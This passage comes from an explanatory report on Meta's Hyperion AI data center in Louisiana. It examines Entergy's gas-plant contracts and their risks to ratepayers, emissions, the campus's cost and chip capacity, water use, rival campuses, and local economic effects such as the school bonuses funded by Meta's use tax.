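The amount at stake would be much larger if Meta left sooner. At the end of 2035, for example, about $10 billion of the plants' capital cost would still be unpaid. The contract includes an early termination fee, but the fee does not cover plants that Entergy decides to keep.

1. The contract ends early.
2. Entergy identifies the plants it wants to keep for its other customers. The contract calls these "retained generators", and they can include plants that are still under construction.
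3. Entergy can sell or dismantle the rest, and Meta owes the unrecovered costs.
4. Entergy asks the commission to let it recover the remaining cost of the retained plants from its other customers.

Entergy earns a return on plants it keeps but not on ones it sells, so it has a reason to keep them. Burgess objects that if spare capacity always counts as a benefit, Entergy could justify keeping any surplus, however much it cost.

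This is a serious gap in the contract. The early termination fee is supposed to make Meta pay for leaving, yet Entergy could choose an option under which Meta pays much less and other customers pay more. The commission could refuse, but it has no rules for deciding when a retained plant is worth its cost. Burgess wants it to set these rules now and to bar Entergy from charging other customers for retained plants until 2048. Entergy would then have to find another large customer in the meantime or let its shareholders take the loss.

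Meta Platforms guarantees Evest's payments, and the contract also requires collateral and insurance against default. The insurance would initially last only three to five years, but Entergy says it will renew or replace it. Burgess doubts that the parent guarantee is enough and cites a lawsuit in which US states are seeking more than $1 trillion from Meta. The states may not win that amount, and Meta can easily afford its contract today. But Entergy would be most likely to need the guarantee if Meta were in serious financial trouble, when Meta would be least able to pay.

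### Whether Meta needs all seven plants

Burgess proposes that the commission approve only Richland units 1 and 2 soon, consider units 3 and 4 several months later, and leave the Pointe Coupee plants until 2029. Other resources would help meet Meta's demand through 2033:

- 3,016 MW from the four Richland plants
- about 500 MW from Entergy's existing and already planned resources
- 500 MW of new batteries and demand response, in which customers agree to use less when the grid is under strain
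- about 385 MW from helping other customers use less electricity.

This comes to about 4,400 MW, close to the above estimate of Meta's maximum demand. It leaves little reserve, so the plan also depends on the batteries Entergy has proposed, new solar power and possibly cuts in demand at the campus.

Burgess has an ambitious efficiency target of 70 MW of new demand saved a year, for about $91 million. Entergy's current program saves about 14 MW a year for $18.6 million, but a draft study for Entergy suggests that 300 to 400 MW is possible by 2033. Burgess argues that Meta could pay for more efficiency work than regulators would normally charge to other customers.

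Entergy says that Meta's schedule and its need for power around the clock left few realistic options. It considered an all-gas plan, larger plants and a plan that relied only on transmission, but it did not use a model to find the cheapest combination of resources. When the two groups asked about approving the plants in stages, Entergy replied that this would be "inefficient" and overburden everyone involved in the case. Staged approval may be less efficient administratively, but this reply does not address the argument that waiting would give the commission better information about Meta's demand.

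The case for waiting is strongest for the Pointe Coupee plants, which open last, cost the most per plant, probably need a new pipeline, and account for most of the cost that will still be unpaid in 2048.

Meta could also use less power when the grid needs it most. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, 2025) lists several ways a data center can do this, including moving calculations to another time or place and using power generated on site. A customer that can cut back at peak times may need fewer plants. Arbaje says Entergy dismissed the idea because Meta was not interested. Burgess writes that Entergy's plan includes a modest contribution from efficiency and demand response, but the passages about reducing demand at the campus are heavily redacted.

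A rough calculation shows why the critics think this deserves more study. Suppose Meta could avoid one 754 MW plant by cutting its demand by that amount for 50 hours a year. At the chip prices used earlier, this would idle about $9.4 billion of chips during those hours. If the chips last five years, the lost use is worth about $11 million a year. A $1.84 billion plant, depreciated over 20 years with a 7 percent return, would cost about $220 million in its first year.

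The real saving would be smaller. Entergy would also have to replace the electricity that a gas plant generates during the rest of the year. Fifty hours would not cover another plant's maintenance closure, which can last weeks. Meta may also value its computing time at far more than the cost of the chips, especially if a pause delays the training of a new model.

Miller recommends an hour-by-hour study of how often shortages would occur. Miller's example is a Hawaiian Electric analysis that calculated the risk for each hour of the day in each month. Adding a small generator removed most of the risky hours, and the few that remained might have been fixed more cheaply, for instance by changing when batteries charge. Miller thinks a similar study, combined with changes to Entergy's maintenance schedule, could show that one or more of the seven plants is unnecessary. That is a good reason to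 do the study, but Miller has not shown that fewer plants would be enough.

The two groups filed this testimony on 31 July, and Entergy's formal response was due on 14 August. An Entergy spokesperson told News From The States that the company was reviewing the testimony and still expected about $2.6 billion in savings. The Sierra Club, which had joined the 2025 settlement, also filed testimony and asked the commission to make Meta more directly responsible for the cost of the plants. The commission is due to vote in December.

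### The Cottonwood purchase

Entergy also wanted to buy Cottonwood, a 21-year-old, 1.26 GW gas plant in East Texas, for $1.8 billion. The plant was not part of either contract with Meta. Entergy said it needed the power for its customers in general.

In June 2026 Lane Sisung, the commission's consultant, disputed this, finding that Entergy's near-term need came mainly from "the timing and magnitude of the extraordinary Meta-Related Load Additions". Axios reported that the purchase could add $8 or more to an average customer's monthly bill. Straight Arrow News' *Louisiana utility’s plan to buy Texas power plant derailed over ratepayer cost* gives $9, citing the Times-Picayune.

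Entergy replied that Cottonwood had been in its plans before Meta was a potential customer, and that it would replace old plants and support growth across the state. Meta called Sisung's report "inaccurate speculation". Entergy does have other reasons to want more capacity, since it plans to retire two units at its Little Gypsy plant by 2030 and one at Big Cajun 2 by 2031. But Sisung argued that even if Entergy had always intended to buy Cottonwood, it could have needed the plant sooner because Meta's demand will start to grow before all of Meta's own plants are ready.

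Sisung reached this conclusion after helping negotiate the 2025 settlement and defending it to the commissioners. The bill increase would have been about as large as each customer's monthly benefit from the second Meta contract, if Entergy divided the benefit it expects equally. Entergy dropped the purchase after the criticism, but says it will look for ways to reduce the initial effect on bills and try again.

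### Emissions and the clean-energy pledge

IEEFA estimates that the ten gas plants will emit about 26 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. That is more than the combined 23.9 million tons it lists for three of Louisiana's largest emitters: a fertilizer plant, a gas export terminal and a power station.

An efficient new combined-cycle plant burns about 6.5 million British thermal units of gas to generate a megawatt-hour, which releases about 0.345 metric tons of carbon dioxide. The table applies this rate to all 7,540 MW.

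| Average output | Electricity per year (millions of MWh) | Carbon dioxide (millions of metric tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of capacity | 39.6 | 13.7 |
| 80% of capacity | 52.8 | 18.2 |
| 100% of capacity | 66.1 | 22.8 |

The last row equals about 25 million US short tons, so IEEFA's figure is close to the most the plants could emit if they ran at full power all year, which they will not do. Emissions of about 14 to 18 million metric tons are more likely. That range does not include methane that leaks from gas wells and pipelines, or subtract any emissions the new plants would avoid by replacing older ones.

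Meta has pledged to match all of the campus's electricity use with clean and renewable energy. Its two agreements with Entergy provide for up to 4,000 MW of renewables. If all of that were solar, it would generate about 8.8 million megawatt-hours a year. The full campus could use 37 to 49 million megawatt-hours a year, including cooling, so the solar power would match about a fifth of its use.

Entergy may also be slow to build the renewables. IEEFA says the utility has had approval for about 3,000 MW for almost two years but has only 271 MW so far. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Threats in Louisiana* (2026) predicts that, under the state's current policies, gas will continue to meet the growing demand from data centers. Even the first three plants make it harder for Entergy to meet its target of cutting its emissions by 50 percent by 2030, according to Energy Central's *Entergy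 CEO expects data centers to drive 13% near-term annual sales growth*.

Entergy says the seven new plants will be able to add carbon capture and burn some hydrogen in the future. One of its witnesses acknowledged that no gas-fired combined-cycle plant in the United States has successfully used carbon capture, usually because of cost.

Future climate rules could be expensive for customers. Entergy assumed no price on carbon through 2048 when it calculated the benefits. If the ten plants emitted 18 million metric tons a year, a charge of $10 a ton would come to $180 million a year. Burgess says the second contract would not protect other customers from such a cost.

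## July 2026: the expansion to 5 gigawatts and $50 billion

Entergy had been seeking approval for seven more gas plants since March, so by summer it was fairly obvious that Meta wanted a much larger campus. On 13 July, Meta confirmed the expansion to 5 GW and $50 billion and promised over 1,000 jobs once the site is operating. Louisiana Economic Development said the buildings would cover nearly 10 million square feet and the campus would be the largest in Meta's fleet.

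Much of Meta's announcement is about the parish. It begins with teachers' bonuses and mentions the owners of a taco restaurant and a coffee shop well before the $50 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Meta expands colossal Hyperion AI supercluster plans to 5GW* interpreted the promises of local spending as an attempt to calm opposition to data centers. Lake cites a Gallup poll from March in which seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area.

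According to the state's version, Meta will contribute $215 million over its agreement with Entergy to home energy efficiency and to a program that helps customers pay their bills. The state also lists Entergy's Waterford 3 reactor among the agreement's nuclear uprates.

Governor Landry presented the expansion at a press conference the same day. When a reporter asked about the term sheet, which sets out a deal's main terms, Landry said he did not know what it looked like, according to WRKF. "And I really don't care," he added, because, he said, Meta was producing results the state had never seen.

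### How the plan grew

The table compares the three versions of the project. The first column comes mainly from the Office of the Governor of Louisiana's *Landry Says Investment ‘A Game Changer for Our State’*. The second combines the terms of the Blue Owl joint venture with local reporting in Richland Today's *Price tag nearly triples for Meta site*.

| | December 2024 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
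|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 billion | $27 billion | more than $50 billion |
| Computing capacity | more than 2 GW | 2.064 GW | 5 GW |
| Floor area (square feet) | 4 million | 4 million | nearly 10 million |
| Land | 2,250 acres | about 2,600 acres | more than 3,200 acres |
| Construction jobs at peak | 5,000 | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| Permanent jobs | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Local infrastructure | more than $200 million | $300 million by spring 2026 | more than $1 billion |
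| Completion | 2030 | leases begin in 2029 | 2036, according to officials |

State officials describe the expansion as a fivefold increase, which is true of the announced cost, but capacity and floor area have grown only about two and a half times. The original $10 billion was a minimum that evidently left out much of the cost of the buildings and their equipment, because ten months later a campus of the same size cost $27 billion. Susan Bourgeois said at the time that the increase did not come from cost overruns or inflation and could be a sign of future expansion. But S&P gave the capacity of the $27 billion project as 2.064 GW when it rated the project, so $27 billion seems to have been a more complete cost for the original plan, and the new $50 billion figure is slightly less than double that.

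In July 2025, a year before the expansion, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Hyperion would grow to 5 GW over several years and that Meta would spend "hundreds of billions of dollars" on computing, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Says Meta to Spend $50 Billion on Louisiana Data Center*. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Louisiana Data Center to Cost $50 Billion, Trump Says* (2025) reports that President Trump put the cost at $50 billion at a cabinet meeting on 26 August 2025, where he held up a picture of the data center superimposed on Manhattan, which he said Zuckerberg had given him. Meta's public statements still mentioned only an investment of more than $10 billion. As late as October, Louisiana Economic Development said that Meta had not officially told it of any plan to expand.

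The July announcement confirmed the 5-gigawatt size and $50 billion price, which people following the project already knew. It added the floor area, the new job numbers and the $1 billion for roads, water and wastewater.

Meta had also bought the state's 1,420 acres at Holly Ridge in September 2025 and, at about the same time, some 1,200 adjacent acres from private owners. Goldman (2026), in *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size*, then reported that the company had quietly bought roughly 1,400 more acres to the west. Half a dozen people who worked for companies on or around the site said this land was for a second phase. Goldman saw heavy equipment, workers and utility markings there, though the assessor's office still listed the previous owner, George B. Franklin & Sons. Meta declined to comment. It announced the expansion five months after Goldman's report.

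Published figures for the total area range from 3,200 acres to nearly 4,000. The purchases add up to about 4,000, so the lower figure may cover only the part that Meta intends to develop.

### What $50 billion buys

Fifty billion dollars for 5 GW comes to $10 billion per gigawatt. The table compares this with several published estimates, in billions of dollars per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the cost between computing equipment and construction. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates from Nvidia and the research firm Bernstein. Foxconn, which manufactures AI servers, gave a price for Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation of chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

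| Estimate | Computing equipment | Buildings, power and cooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 26 | 12 | 38 |
| Bernstein | about 20 | about 15 | 35 |
| Foxconn | about 32 | about 15 | up to 47 |
| Nvidia | – | – | 50 to 60 |
| Hyperion, first phase | – | 13 | – |
| Hyperion, July 2026 | – | 10 | – |

The splits for Bernstein and Foxconn are calculated from their prices per rack. Bernstein attributes $3.4 million of a $5.9 million rack to computing hardware and the rest to physical infrastructure. By Foxconn's figures, a gigawatt supports up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32.4 billion of equipment.

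The $50 billion cannot include the chips. Even at Bernstein's price, the lowest of these, a complete 5 GW campus would cost $175 billion. $50 billion looks a little low even for the buildings alone, which would cost $60 billion at Epoch AI's rate and $65 billion at the price of Hyperion's first phase. Meta did say "more than" $50 billion, and it may expect later buildings to be cheaper.

Meta calls the expansion itself an investment of more than $50 billion, which could mean $50 billion on top of the earlier $27 billion. The state describes the same sum as the commitment to the whole project, and most reporters understood it that way. If the money is for the expansion alone, the additional 3 GW would cost about $17 billion per gigawatt, still less than half the price of a data center with chips.

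SiliconANGLE's *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (2026) cites Bloomberg, which also found in its own reporting that the $50 billion leaves out the chips, and that the chips and some related items bring the total to $250 billion. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*, accurately calls the $50 billion a "baseline infrastructure budget". In the spring, The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is the most expensive* had put the total at more than $200 billion.

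Both totals are plausible. 5 GW would cost $190 billion at Epoch AI's rate, up to $235 billion at Foxconn's and $250 billion to $300 billion at Nvidia's. The total will depend mostly on which chips Meta buys and when. Meta has not confirmed any figure above $50 billion, according to Business Report's *Meta to spend an additional $40B to expand colossal Louisiana data center*.

Higher chip prices also make the sales tax exemption more valuable. The earlier estimate of about $8 billion in savings for the full campus assumed $87.5 billion of chips. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, the computing equipment for 5 GW would cost $130 billion, and Meta would avoid nearly $12 billion in tax at a 9.11 percent rate. If the equipment cost $200 billion, the difference between Bloomberg's total and Meta's, the saving would be about $18 billion. Neither estimate includes savings on replacement equipment.

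Meta has not said who will finance the expansion. Quartz (2026) noted that the company named no partner for it, and Tom's Hardware found no explanation of how the larger plan would affect the Blue Owl venture.

### How many chips 5 gigawatts could run

Meta has not announced how many chips the campus will hold, but the number can be estimated from the power they need. A recent expansion at Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that Oracle runs for OpenAI, is a good starting point.

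1. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the Texas campus added 100,800 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the autumn of 2026, and its IT power rose from 618 to 824 MW.
2. Dividing the extra 206 MW by 100,800 gives 2.04 kilowatts per chip. This includes a share of the memory, networking and other equipment that the chip needs.
3. Dividing 5 GW by 2.04 kilowatts gives about 2.4 million chips.

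A rack of 72 such chips would account for 147 kilowatts, which fits the figure of more than 100 kilowatts for a standard Nvidia rack.

Meta will probably fill most of the campus with later chips that are more powerful and use more electricity. If each rack holds 72 Vera Rubin processors, Foxconn's 3,557 racks per gigawatt would hold about 256,000. Five gigawatts would then power about 1.3 million, roughly half the number of B300s.

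Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would provide the same capacity, because fewer chips are needed as they improve. The B300s in Texas added about 255,000 H100 equivalents, so 5 GW of B300s would provide 6.2 million. Epoch AI projects that Hyperion's first phase will provide 5.24 million from 2,064 MW. At that efficiency, 5 GW would provide about 12.7 million. Epoch AI evidently expects Meta to install chips that do about twice as much work per watt as the B300.

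SiliconANGLE expects some of Hyperion's chips to be Meta's own rather than Nvidia's. Meta designed its chips mainly for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. The most advanced of them is twice as fast as Meta's current generation and uses about 40 percent more electricity, so it does about 1.4 times as much work per watt.

### Buildings and construction

Satellite images provide the best public record of progress. Epoch AI's page, which it updated on 27 November 2026, describes nine buildings in the first phase. Workers began to clear the land in December 2024, and ten months later they were laying foundations. By April 2026 two buildings had finished roofs. The latest image, from 19 September, shows the following:

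| Building | State on 19 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | complete, with cooling equipment nearly in place |
| 6 | roof complete, cooling nearly in place |
| 7 | roof and cooling nearly complete |
| 5 | roof almost complete, cooling under way |
| 4 and 8 | under construction |
| 9 | outline visible |

None of these buildings has computing power in operation yet. "Complete" means that a building looks finished in satellite images, and crews may still have much electrical work and other fitting-out to do inside.

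The nine buildings would average about 230 MW and 440,000 square feet each. If Meta repeats the design, a campus of 5 GW and 10 million square feet would need about 22 buildings, or 13 more. Estimates from power and from floor area are almost the same, which suggests that the second phase will repeat the first on a larger scale. Meta has not published a layout, though, and denser racks could reduce the number of buildings.

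Epoch AI projects that the campus will have 1,117 MW of IT power at the end of 2028, when the two gas plants beside it should open, and 2,064 MW at the end of 2029, when the third plant should open. According to Quartz, a Meta spokesperson told CNBC that the site should reach 2 GW by 2030 but gave no date for the full 5 GW.

Epoch AI earlier projected that Hyperion would reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028, compared with 2.8 million at the end of that year on the November page. Three of the buildings already look finished, so the opening date seems more likely to depend on the power supply than on construction. Entergy could supply some power from elsewhere on its grid before its new plants open, which might let the first computers start sooner.

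State officials expect the whole campus to be finished in 2036, and KPEL gives the same year for the full permanent workforce. Entergy plans to open the last of its seven additional gas plants five years earlier, in July 2031. If Meta installs its computers gradually until 2036, it will not need all of that capacity at first, which would strengthen Burgess's case for delaying the three Pointe Coupee plants. But the 2036 date may apply only to the last buildings or jobs, with most of the computers running much earlier. Entergy's projection of a surplus after 2031 suggests that it expects Meta's demand to grow quickly. Meta has not published a year-by-year schedule, which would settle the question.

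### Cooling and water

Once the coolant has carried heat out of the racks, the campus has to release that heat outdoors. It can evaporate water, which uses less electricity, or blow air over sealed pipes with large fans, which uses less water.

Neither July announcement describes Hyperion's cooling system or states how much water it will use. Business Report says the campus will need more than 2 GW for purposes other than computing, so its total power would be at least 1.4 times its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and says air cooling tends to need a higher ratio than evaporative cooling. A ratio of 1.4 would therefore fit a design that uses relatively little water. This is weak evidence, though, because the extra 2 GW may simply reflect the capacity of the ten gas plants, which include a reserve.

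Landry said at the press conference that some newer data centers use less water than farms in the region. As a rough comparison, if farmers would otherwise have put one foot of irrigation water a year on all 3,200 acres at Hyperion, they would have used about a billion gallons. With its computers running at 70 percent of capacity, the full campus would use about 31 billion kilowatt-hours a year for computing, so it could consume no more than about 0.13 liters of water per kilowatt-hour to stay below that amount. A campus that relied mainly on air cooling could probably do this, but one that evaporated water throughout the year probably could not.

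Meta plans to return all the water the site consumes to local watersheds, and to invest in wetland restoration and water infrastructure. The pledge resembles its promise to match the site's electricity with clean energy. It sets no limit on how much water the campus may use, and Meta could fulfill it through projects some distance away. Water levels in nearby wells could still drop in a dry summer, even if Meta returned the same amount of water to the wider region over the year. The risk depends on how much water the site uses and where that water comes from, and neither announcement states either.

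### What Meta wants the computing for

The project grew out of a goal Zuckerberg set in 2023. According to a Bloomberg feature summarized in Chowdhry's *Meta*, he told employees he wanted a cluster of a million Nvidia graphics processors. The company then began to look for land and enough electricity to run them. Hyperion's first phase alone could run just over a million B300s at 2.04 kilowatts each.

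Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, will use the campus to train and run future models. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In early 2026 Zuckerberg created Meta Compute, a group led by some of the company's most senior executives, to secure the computing power for this work. Goldman reports that Zuckerberg wrote that Meta planned tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade and eventually hundreds or more, of which Hyperion's 5 GW would be a small part.

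Zuckerberg has said that Meta is exploring whether to rent out some of the capacity as part of a cloud business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already have large cloud businesses, through which they can sell computing power that they do not need for their own AI. A cloud business would similarly let Meta recover some of its costs if its own models needed less computing than it expected. It would also make Meta's demand for electricity depend partly on how well it competed with those three companies.

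### Capital spending and investors

In the spring of 2026, Meta raised its forecast of capital spending for the year to between $125 billion and $145 billion. It spent $72.2 billion in 2025. If revenue stayed at its first-quarter pace, capital spending would equal 56 to 64 percent of revenue for the year.

Meta's shares fell more than 6 percent in after-hours trading when it announced the higher forecast, according to The Next Web, but the company completed a $25 billion bond sale the same day. It was also cutting 8,000 jobs and canceling 6,000 open positions. Analysts at Evercore expected the layoffs to save about $3 billion a year, while Bank of America expected $7 billion to $8 billion. Even savings of $8 billion would cover only about 6 percent of the capital spending.

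By July, investors' mood had improved. Tom's Hardware reported that the announcement followed Meta's best week on the stock market since early 2024 and attributed the gain to new AI models, so it is hard to tell what shareholders thought of Hyperion.

Hyperion probably accounts for only a modest share of Meta's 2026 capital spending, because the joint venture is paying for most of the first phase's buildings and Meta has not yet put any computers into operation there. The largest cost, computing equipment, comes later. If Meta spent $200 billion on it in equal amounts from 2028 to 2035, that would be $25 billion a year, or about a fifth of the 2026 total.

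Owning such a campus is also expensive from year to year. In a model of a typical 1 GW data center, Epoch AI spreads the purchase costs over the life of the equipment, includes the cost of capital and adds running costs. The total is $8.5 billion a year, or $42.5 billion for 5 GW. The result depends heavily on how long the servers last:

| Life of the servers | Annual cost of 1 GW | Annual cost of 5 GW |
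|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13 billion | $65 billion |
| Epoch AI's main estimate | $8.5 billion | $42.5 billion |
| 7 years | $7 billion | $35 billion |

The middle figure equals almost a fifth of Meta's revenue at its pace in early 2026. The model uses national averages and an older generation of Nvidia chips, so it is only a rough guide to Hyperion.

Electricity is a small part of this cost. At the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of computers would use about $590 million of electricity a year, or 7 percent of the total. Wccftech puts the figure at $1.3 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks, which is still small compared with the cost of the racks. This helps explain why Meta accepted large minimum charges for new gas plants. Meta can afford expensive electricity more easily than a finished campus waiting for power.

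S&P analyst Naveen Sarma told PitchBook that Meta wanted to be able to walk away if its strategy changed or if "this 'bubble cracks'". The four-year leases give Meta some of that flexibility with the buildings, but they don't help it recover the money it has spent on chips. Meta could move the chips or sell them, though probably at a much lower price if other companies were cutting back too.

### The largest rival campuses

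Several rivals already operate very large campuses. The table uses Epoch AI estimates from late 2026, and the last row scales up the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Hyperion's first phase.

| Campus | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
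| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Hyperion, November 2026 | Meta | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperion, end of 2029 | Meta | 2,064 | 5,240,000 |
| Hyperion at 5 GW | Meta | 5,000 | about 12,700,000 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third-most computing capacity, because its chips perform fewer computations per watt. The order of the top three by power is uncertain. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the estimates for these three sites differ by less than that.

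At 5 GW, Hyperion would have almost five times the power of today's largest campus. The 96 data centers in Epoch AI's database total 15.1 GW, so Hyperion would equal a third of that. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30 to 79 percent.

Comparing Hyperion's future size with its rivals' present size favors Meta, since they will keep growing during the three or more years before Hyperion's first phase is complete. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* (November 2026) predicts that future sites will be far larger than today's. Epoch AI had earlier projected that Goodnight, a Google DeepMind campus, would reach 2 million H100 equivalents in October 2027, well before Hyperion's first large block of computing opens.

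Another contender is the site that the data center company QTS is developing in Cedar Rapids. On 30 October 2026 Epoch AI marked Meta as the likely owner and user of the chips there, though it labeled this speculative. It also cut the site's projected capacity from 3.67 million H100 equivalents to 2.25 million. Meta is also building Prometheus, a 1 GW cluster in Ohio that it planned to bring online in 2026. Until Hyperion has power, Meta will have to train its models at Prometheus and other sites.

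## What construction has done to Richland Parish

Richland Parish had been losing people and jobs for decades before Meta arrived. A quarter of its residents live below the poverty line, according to *Meta's $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos* (Goldman, 2026). The owner of a local bus company puts the region's median income at $42,000. Most of the land around Holly Ridge grew soybeans and cotton, and the two towns nearest the site are mostly Black.

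Tax records suggest how small the parish's economy was. In April 2024, the school board asked voters for a new 0.25% sales tax, which it expected to raise $1,032,000 a year, according to Richland Parish School Board's *Parishwide School Board Proposition* (2024). That implies about $413 million in taxable sales a year parishwide. Even at the $10 billion announced that December, Meta's project would cost 24 times as much.

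### Work for local companies

By December 2025, a year after work began, Meta had signed contracts worth $875 million with more than 160 Louisiana businesses, 84 percent of them from the northeast of the state, according to Meta's *One Year In*. By July 2026 the total had passed $1.6 billion. New contracts averaged about $73 million a month in the first year and about $100 million a month in the next seven months.

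It is hard to tell how much of this money stayed in the parish. The 84 percent is a share of companies, so a few large contractors from elsewhere in Louisiana could hold most of the contracts by value. Local companies also have to buy steel, machinery and other supplies, often from outside the region. Goldman found that contractors from states such as Texas and Arkansas supply many of the site's materials, meals and logistics services. The $1.6 billion is about 6 percent of the $27 billion budget for the first phase, although Meta has not said how much of that budget it had spent by July.

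Some local businesses have clearly grown a lot. The table combines examples from Goldman and from Meta's July announcement.

| Business | Change since the project began |
|---|---|
| Mayo Tours (charter buses) | from 40 coaches to 102 |
| HeBrews Coffee | from 40 customers on a good day to over 130, with three shops |
| ServiceMaster Action Cleaning, Monroe | twice as many employees |
| Copeland Electric, Monroe | about 40 percent more hiring |
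| Holy Dippers (portable restrooms) | new company, with 58 units on site by March 2026 |
| Opal's Orange Food Truck | from 100–120 orders a day to fewer than 40 |

The first four examples came from Meta or Grow NELA, the regional development group, so they are probably among the best cases. Mayo Tours' owner says most of the company's drivers at the site now earn over $80,000 a year, nearly twice the regional median. Two of the companies are in Monroe, the region's main city, about 30 minutes west of the site, which suggests that some of the benefit goes outside the parish.

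Katie and Logan Stewart put more than $40,000 of their savings into their food truck, Opal's, after seeing construction workers ask on Facebook for places to eat. Then DPR, one of the three main contractors, hired an out-of-state company to feed workers on site, and most of the Stewarts' customers stopped coming out for lunch. Two new food truck parks opposite the main entrances charged $1,500 to $2,500 a month, which the couple could not afford. "It felt like a slap in the face," Katie Stewart told Goldman. Business picked up after a local journalist wrote about the truck, and the Stewarts won a catering job with Meta.

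Meta replied that its contractors needed a caterer that could feed thousands of people, and that local vendors still supplied more than 600 meals a day. That would provide one meal a day for roughly one in six of the project's approximately 3,700 workers.

Amber Perez, the journalist who writes about the project, says that contracts do not simply go to the company with the best price and qualifications, and that many residents think they go to people with political and business connections. Goldman's report gives no evidence that any particular contract went to the wrong company. But one of the successful owners, Chris Holyfield of Holy Dippers, also owned an office building in Monroe where Meta leased space before it announced the project. Holyfield had heard from the construction companies' leaders that the area was "about to explode". People with such contacts could prepare earlier than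 the Stewarts, who learned from Facebook what workers wanted.

### Training and public works

Meta is giving $5 million to Louisiana Delta Community College for scholarships. Starting with the class of 2026, everyone who graduates from a high school in the parish can get a full scholarship for a trade certificate or course related to data centers. The college has also started a construction training program with Meta. If the average scholarship cost $5,000, for example, the donation would pay for 1,000 of them, one for each permanent job Meta expects. Graduates would still have to compete with applicants from elsewhere.

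Meta has promised more than $1 billion for local infrastructure and had spent over $300 million of it by March 2026. Much of this work also serves the campus, so its value to residents depends on which roads and water systems Meta improves. Smaller gifts include $300,000 for parks and landmarks in Rayville, Delhi and Mangham, the parish's three municipalities, and equipment money for the sheriff's office and the Holly Ridge fire district.

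### How the school bonuses work

The most visible gain has gone to school employees. In June 2026, experienced certified teachers received bonuses of about $50,900, up from a maximum of $10,200 the year before. Teachers' salaries in the parish range from around $29,000 to $52,000, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Teachers Receive Massive Bonuses After Big Tech’s Data Center Comes To Town*, so some bonuses were larger than a year's pay. The bonus money comes from the 1 percent local sales tax that Meta pays despite its exemption.

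1. Meta and its contractors buy materials for the site. The parish can tax goods such as dirt and concrete when a buyer has them delivered there, even if the seller is elsewhere. This is called a use tax.
2. Meta pays the parish 1 percent of the cost.
3. A local ordinance directs that 1 percent to bonuses for school employees, according to Lake.
4. The school board pays the bonuses at the end of the school year. First-year teachers get a quarter of the full amount, second-year teachers half and third-year teachers three-quarters. Teachers with four or more years get all of it.

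The rules in the last step come from Econostrum's *Thousands of Teachers Set for Massive Year-End Checks* (2026), which also gives a maximum bonus of $17,472 for support staff such as bus drivers and custodians. The parish has argued about the gap between teachers and other staff before. In 1980 bus drivers sued the school board over how it divided a sales tax that voters had approved in 1968, according to an opinion by Judge Fred W. Jones Jr. The drivers lost, and the appeal court held that the board could decide how to divide the money, according to a summary on the legal site Leagle. The 1968 tax may be the same one that pays for today's bonuses.

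At 1 percent, a single bonus of $50,900 takes about $5.1 million of taxable purchases. There are several ways to estimate the total:

| Evidence | Calculation | Taxable purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's payment to the parish in May 2026 | $22.4 million at 1% | $2.2 billion |
| Fivefold increase in the top bonus | five times $4.1 million, at 1% | $2.1 billion |
| Extra sales tax in nine months, if all at 1% | $26.9 million at 1% | $2.7 billion |
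| Extra sales tax in nine months, if all at 5% | $26.9 million at 5% | $0.5 billion |

The $4.1 million in the second row is what a 1 percent tax would have raised in a normal year before Meta, based on the school board's 2024 estimate. The calculation assumes that bonuses rise in proportion to the tax. Its result is almost the same as the one based on Meta's payment, so roughly $2 billion of purchases is a reasonable estimate. The May payment alone could cover about 440 full bonuses.

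The last two rows use the $42.9 million that the parish collected in the first nine months of the fiscal year, a Wall Street Journal figure quoted by the Pelican Institute. At the previous year's pace, the parish would have collected about $16 million. The range is wide because ordinary shoppers, including construction workers buying groceries and fuel, pay a combined local rate of roughly 5 percent, while Meta pays 1 percent. At 5 percent, the purchases behind Meta's May payment would have brought in about $110 million.

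Tax collections rose much less at first, from $19.3 million in the year to July 2024 to $21.3 million in the year to July 2025, according to Richland Today's *Meta site impact felt in Richland Parish*. The parish's tax administrator, Debby Cooper, attributed much of that rise to use taxes. But the school board had proposed a quarter-percent school safety tax to start in July 2024, which would have raised about half of the extra $2 million by itself. Voters apparently approved it, since the board's current taxes include one for school safety.

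### What the bonuses can and cannot pay for

Superintendent Sheldon Jones says the bonuses have helped with recruitment. In 2026, for the first time in Jones's 30-year career, every teacher the district interviewed was fully certified. Students could benefit for years if those teachers stay, but some may leave if the bonuses fall back to about $10,000.

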